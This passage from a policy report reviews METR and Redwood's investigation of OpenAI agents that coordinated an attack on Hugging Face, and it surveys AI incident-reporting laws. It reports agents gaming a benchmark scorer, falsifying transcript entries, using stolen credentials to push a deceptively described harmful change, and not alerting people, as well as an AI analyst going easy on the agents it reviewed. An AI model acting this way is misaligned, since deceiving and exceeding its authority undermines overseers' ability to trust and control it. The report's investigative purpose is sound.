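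OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though not the description of its general terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the report paraphrases other passages. It also withheld some details of how it trained the research model. The investigators made changes in response to its comments on structure, emphasis and tone. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

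### Missing transcripts

The first transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, about 285 chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, covered only a minority of the attack. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to identify which agent wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could identify who wrote only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

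The investigators learned from the larger set that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A report published after the second visit would have lacked both facts.

They then repeated the test on 100 new messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more, and concluded that their set of transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. If the true figure were only 95 percent, a result at least this good would occur about 4 percent of the time, so their estimate is reasonable. But OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for the board, and the test used messages from the same board, so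 both would miss an agent that joined the attack without using it. The investigators found agents communicating elsewhere, but judged this to be a small share of the total.

Many transcripts also had gaps or ended early, so together they captured a little over 90 percent of board activity. None gave times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see the time. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and predicted each from the known times around it. The median error was 12 seconds, but the method was much less reliable where known times were sparse, and one prediction was off by about nine hours.

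### Falsified records and a missing model

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained false entries, in which the record of an action did not match what had happened. The agents were practicing ways to fool ExploitGym's automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators could not rule out more skillful ones, which would be hard to detect. They argue that if agents had become that skillful, some falsifications of intermediate skill should also have turned up. This argument is sensible but not conclusive, because their search missed several false entries that they found by other means.

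The message board may also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because agents had gained control of its storage system the day before. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but had no transcripts from July 19.

METR and Redwood also could not run the research model. OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the most useful experiments. METR and Redwood could not test their explanations by resampling, as Anthropic had. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model had run only about one in twenty of the agents.

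### AI models as investigators

Three people could not have read all the evidence. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, reading 1,300 of them would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior, rated the examples they found and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples and read many of the messages and parts of the transcripts, though the agents had usually chosen those parts. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis for three of the twelve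 searches.

One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, the analysts tended to side with the agents whose transcripts they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

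METR warns that the examples in its report may therefore be too charitable about deception and may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. METR saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Having another company's model analyze a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check, because that model would be less likely to share Sol's tendencies.

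### Which findings were firm

METR calls its answers preliminary but stands by its main conclusions. The safest findings seem to be those that don't depend on an AI analyst's interpretation of motive. These include the findings that agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, that two models ran all or nearly all of the agents in the attack, and that some transcripts contain false entries. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because GPT-5.6 Sol decided which agents counted as attackers, but a moderate error would still leave hundreds.

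The findings on concealment are more tentative. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about deceiving people, though METR says its searches could have missed stronger examples. In three to six cases, an agent considered alerting a person to what was happening, but none did.

### Where the accounts disagree

OpenAI published its own report on August 26, the same day as METR's. Neither report resolves the differences between the two, because METR had not seen OpenAI's report and METR's terms did not include checking it.

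The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and had tried to steal them from Hugging Face. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. The agents wanted information from Hugging Face about the scorer, which they expected to reject any answer they had not reached by the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

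METR and Redwood's explanation fits the order of events better, since the agents had the answers before they attacked. If it is right, guarding the solutions more closely would have done little to stop agents that no longer needed them, but removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of their reason to cheat. OpenAI's data support this explanation. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

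The reports also seem to conflict over the false entries. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, while METR found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's statement can be true only if its graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts.

Hugging Face could describe the attack as its target. It counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) contrasted the company's 23 pages with OpenAI's short update. A month later, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Forlini still found Hugging Face's account more technical than OpenAI's full report,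 which also omitted the exact prompt. But Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning. METR and Redwood could, but they relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in. OpenAI had also contributed to Hugging Face's postmortem, so agreement between the two companies' accounts is not wholly independent confirmation.

Only OpenAI could look for a cause in training. It reports that cheating and attempts to probe surrounding systems became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them. In one run, the rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The rewards are a plausible explanation, but OpenAI doesn't report training a model without them to see whether the behavior disappeared.

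### Was it independent?

Some critics said an inquiry on these terms was too narrow to count as independent. OpenAI chose the period and could edit the result, and METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. Agents were already leaving each other messages on the first day of the period, so the investigators could not study how that began. One objection was that the investigators should have insisted on records from before that day or withdrawn.

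METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It argues that early access is very valuable, and that OpenAI's willingness to share more data set a strong precedent.

The report contradicts OpenAI on the motive and apparently on the false entries, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not control the conclusions. If the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's version of both. The criticism of the scope is harder to answer. OpenAI added a question about the benchmark, which other researchers had built, while its own safeguards and response remained outside the scope. The benchmark contributed to the incident, but so did decisions that the investigators could not examine.

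### The questions still open

The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a list of what such an investigation should establish. The table compares that list, as The Decoder and METR's later report describe it, with the two reports of August 26.

| METR's question | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Answered | Names the same two |
| Under what conditions? | Mostly answered | Similar account, without the exact prompt |
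| Which safeguards were active? | Noted that some were off; did not assess them | Described |
| How did the agents' reasoning change? | Answered, largely through AI analysis | Some discussion |
| Did they try to deceive people? | Tentatively, only rarely | Little evidence that they did |
| Did copies of a model work together? | Answered: on a large scale | Agrees |
| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Open | Describes related cases since May |
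| Would the agents have done worse in other conditions? | Open | Open |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behavior? | Open | Partly answered |
| Did it emerge suddenly? | Open | Partly: some forms grew during training |
| Will the planned repairs work? | Open | Early tests only |

In those early tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1 percent of their previous rate. OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested, and it had shut down the research model by July 25.

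METR had also said it would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved, and permission to search the training data for similar behavior. It received most of the transcripts and interviews, but could not run the research model or search its training data. For a deeper study, it suggested training models with parts of the data left out. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepted that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI has kept the research model in restricted storage, so outside investigators could still run those experiments if the company let them.

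## Rules and proposals on who must find the cause and what records to keep

METR could examine OpenAI's records only because OpenAI agreed to it, on terms that OpenAI helped set. Several laws now require companies to report failures of automated systems, but only some require anyone to find the cause. The laws also differ on the deadline, access to other companies' components, and who reads the result.

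### Deadlines for European financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. Firms must record every incident in their information and communication technology and have a process for identifying, documenting and addressing root causes, according to A-Team Insight. They report only "major" incidents to their regulators. Whether an incident is major depends on factors such as how many clients and transactions it affected, how long it lasted and what it cost.

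The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) describes three stages of reporting. The first notice is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm noticed it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours. The final report, which gives the root cause, is due a month after the intermediate report or its latest update. Firms can therefore report an incident before they know its cause. Even a month may be too short for a difficult case. Anthropic, for example, took six weeks to withdraw part of its first explanation of the 2026 hacking incidents.

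In the final report, the firm chooses one or more of five root causes. Firms attributed half of the 3,383 major incidents counted for 2025 to system failures, 32 percent to external events, 19 percent to process failures and 12 percent to human error. The fifth category is malicious action. These categories are broad, and Knight Capital's failure would have fitted three of them.

The figures also count reports rather than faults, and because many small banks share a supplier, one failure can produce dozens of reports. If a payment company's database fails and disrupts 40 banks, the company would call it a system failure, but each bank might report an external event. Firms traced 29 percent of incidents to a third party.

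The analysis leaves out about 15 percent of the incidents that firms reported in 2025 because their final reports had not arrived by February 5, 2026. The normal deadline was around February 4 even for an incident noticed on December 31, so most of the missing reports were probably late or on an extension. The omitted incidents may include those that were hardest to diagnose.

DORA also requires firms' contracts with technology suppliers to include help after an incident. For critical or important functions, the contracts must give the firm and its regulator rights to inspect and audit the supplier. A European bank could use such a contract to ask a vendor how its software treats blank credit limits, but it would first have to suspect the vendor. One wrongly refused applicant would not count as a major incident.

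### US guidance on bank models

US regulators have dealt with faulty models mostly through guidance on preventing them. In SR 11-7, issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator told banks to have people independent of a model's developers check it and to compare its predictions with what happened. The guidance covered models bought from vendors, and it counted the component that delivers data to a model as part of the model. A bank that followed it carefully might have found the problem with blank limits before refusing anyone. But SR 11-7 set no deadline for explaining a failure.

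On April 17, 2026, regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one agency as saying the guidance sets no "enforceable standards" and "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism." The SEC's market access rule, by contrast, is binding.

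The new guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models but excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore applies to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to an AI agent that handles customers' disputes. In July the agencies were still planning to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

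### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own names. High-risk uses include judging people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

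The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a likely causal link, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate "without delay", but the law sets no deadline for finding the cause.

Article 73 also protects evidence by barring a provider from any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, until the provider has told the authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. Suppose a lender's model refuses qualified applicants, and its developer retrains it to see whether the problem goes away. If the retrained model overwrites the old one, nobody can rerun the bad decisions. The developer would have to notify the authorities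 before overwriting the model, but would not need their permission. The wording covers changes made as part of an investigation, and it is less clear whether it covers an emergency repair. In either case, the developer could save a complete copy first.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026. They postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as toys and medical devices. Article 73 still formally applies from August 2, 2026, but it has little or nothing to cover until those rules apply. Most systems already on the market when those rules start to apply stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

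Two other requirements start on the same dates. A system's automatic logs must be kept for at least six months, and providers must have written agreements with component suppliers covering the information and technical access the providers need to comply with the Act.

Authorities can see a provider's documentation and training data. They can demand source code only to check whether a system complies with the Act, and only after other tests have proved insufficient. They must protect trade secrets and delete data they no longer need. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, reports usually go to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

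Banks may have to report AI failures under two sets of rules. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider that already has equivalent reporting duties must report only breaches of fundamental rights. If DORA counts as equivalent, a bank would report a system crash under DORA and discrimination by a system under the AI Act. The Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 discusses such overlaps, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

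### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the largest AI models. California's law is already in force. New York amended its law in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what counts as a "critical safety incident" in New York, and California's definition is nearly the same:

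- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

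California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California's law, as reproduced by CounselStack, lists four items for the report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's list is the same, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, so neither state's list includes the cause.

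The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. It injured nobody, and no published account puts the damage close to $1 billion. Only the last definition could plausibly apply, and lawyers could argue over whether agents practicing ways to fool a benchmark's scorer were deceiving their developer.

| Law | Who must find the cause | Deadline | Access to other companies' components | Who reads the report |
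|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | The financial firm | A month after the latest intermediate report | Through contracts with suppliers | Financial regulators |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider | None for the cause; 2 to 15 days to report | Through written agreements with suppliers | A national authority or the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Nobody | 15 days to report | None | California's Office of Emergency Services |
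| RAISE Act | Nobody | 72 hours to report | None | New York's Department of Financial Services |

The American laws currently require developers to report failures but not to explain the cause. New York's regulator, which also investigated Apple Card, can write further rules and might later require an explanation. DORA and Article 73 already require an investigation, but both rely on the company to investigate its own failure.

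All these deadlines also depend on someone noticing the incident. When Equifax sent out wrong credit scores in 2022, lenders had no sign of a problem. Under a rule like DORA's, they would have faced no deadline until Equifax told them.

### Which records would reveal the cause

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan note that a draft EU code for general-purpose AI called for root-cause analysis without explaining how to do it or what information to use. They propose looking for three kinds of cause.

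System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as unclear instructions, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observed its inputs, understood them, made a decision or carried it out. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to classify visible behavior, without assuming that agents think like people. They expect system and contextual factors to lead to cognitive errors, which come immediately before the harm.

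Different records help investigators test each kind of cause. The system prompt and software change logs show system factors. The user's request, the material the agent read and the state of its tools show contextual factors. The agent's written reasoning and actions are relevant to all three kinds of cause. To rerun the incident, investigators also need the exact version of the model and its settings.

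In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay its bills. A software company built the agent on a model rented from an AI developer. On March 2, the agent receives a forged invoice for $48,200, apparently from the furniture maker's timber supplier, with a note saying the supplier has changed banks. The agent pays it. On April 16, the real supplier asks where its money is.

| Possible cause | Kind | Record that would test it | Who has the record |
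|---|---|---|---|
| The system prompt did not mention changed bank details | System | The prompt and its change log | Software company |
| The list of suppliers' accounts was unavailable | Contextual | The tool's error log for March 2 | Accounting service |
| The agent could pay up to $50,000 without approval | Contextual | The payment tool's settings on March 2 | Furniture maker's bank |
| The agent overlooked the new account number | Cognitive: observation | Its full input, reasoning and actions | AI developer |
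| The agent saw the new number and took the note as proof | Cognitive: understanding | The same | AI developer |

Suppose the investigators restart the agent 20 times from the moment it opened the invoice. It pays 16 times under the original conditions and twice when the list of accounts is available. If the limit for unapproved payments is $10,000 instead of $50,000, the agent can't pay the invoice without approval. Both the unavailable list and the high limit pass the counterfactual test, and lowering the limit would also stop large forgeries that the list would not catch.

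The last two possible causes need different repairs. If the agent overlooked the new number, the software could highlight changed accounts. If it treated the note as genuine, it needs an instruction to confirm such changes by phone. But if the developer deletes its records after 30 days, which was Anthropic's default when Ezell and colleagues wrote, the record of the agent's reasoning is gone two weeks before anyone complains. They recommend that developers store complete logs for an initial period, extend it when someone needs to investigate, and keep logs longer for riskier work such as making purchases. The right period depends on how long failures take to be noticed, so six months would be enough here.

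None of the four laws would require anyone to explain this payment. Paying bills is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, the loss is far too small for the state laws to apply, and the furniture maker is not a financial firm.

Ezell and colleagues' framework is a good way to generate hypotheses, but they haven't shown that it leads to correct diagnoses. Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Using public information, they could not tell whether the agent had failed to recognize the malicious instructions or had recognized them and obeyed. Complete logs would help, but Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 show that a model's written reasoning can be unreliable evidence of why it acted.

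### Privacy, trade secrets and lawsuits

Complete logs contain private information. The furniture maker's logs would include employees' names, bank details and suppliers' prices, and a longer archive would expose more data if it were stolen. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping the full version for investigators who request it. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible in those cases, and suggest restricting who can get such contracts.

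Developers also want to protect their code and training methods. They could still let investigators use a model on the company's premises or through a restricted connection, as they have for some government tests before a release. Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what investigators publish than what they can examine.

Legal liability is a harder problem. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about it discourages full reporting. The furniture maker, for example, wants its $48,200 back, so an engineer at the software company who writes "we never tested changed bank details" gives it evidence for a lawsuit. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but those exemptions alone don't keep a company's documents out of court.

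Aviation offers two partial solutions. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of that regulator and cannot fine anyone, investigates serious accidents. Manufacturers and airlines help the board establish the facts but do not take part in its analysis. In a lawsuit for damages, lawyers can use the investigators' factual findings but not the board's report. The furniture maker could still recover its money under such a system, because the facts would remain available.

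Other companies can't learn from incident reports that are kept confidential. California and New York plan to publish only anonymized totals, which can contain little detail, as Europe's 2025 figures did. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing parts of the incident data. An independent board could go further and publish full accounts of a few important cases, much as the Safety Board does.

An AI board would have some difficulties that the Safety Board does not. A plane crash is obvious and leaves wreckage and flight recorders, but a bad credit score may leave no sign that anything went wrong. Ezell and colleagues also warn that regulators may lack the expertise to investigate AI incidents. A board could hire specialists and ignore minor failures, but it would still depend on companies to keep the right records, so it would need legal powers to secure those records and run the models involved.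 With those powers, a board could have tested the research model that METR was unable to run.
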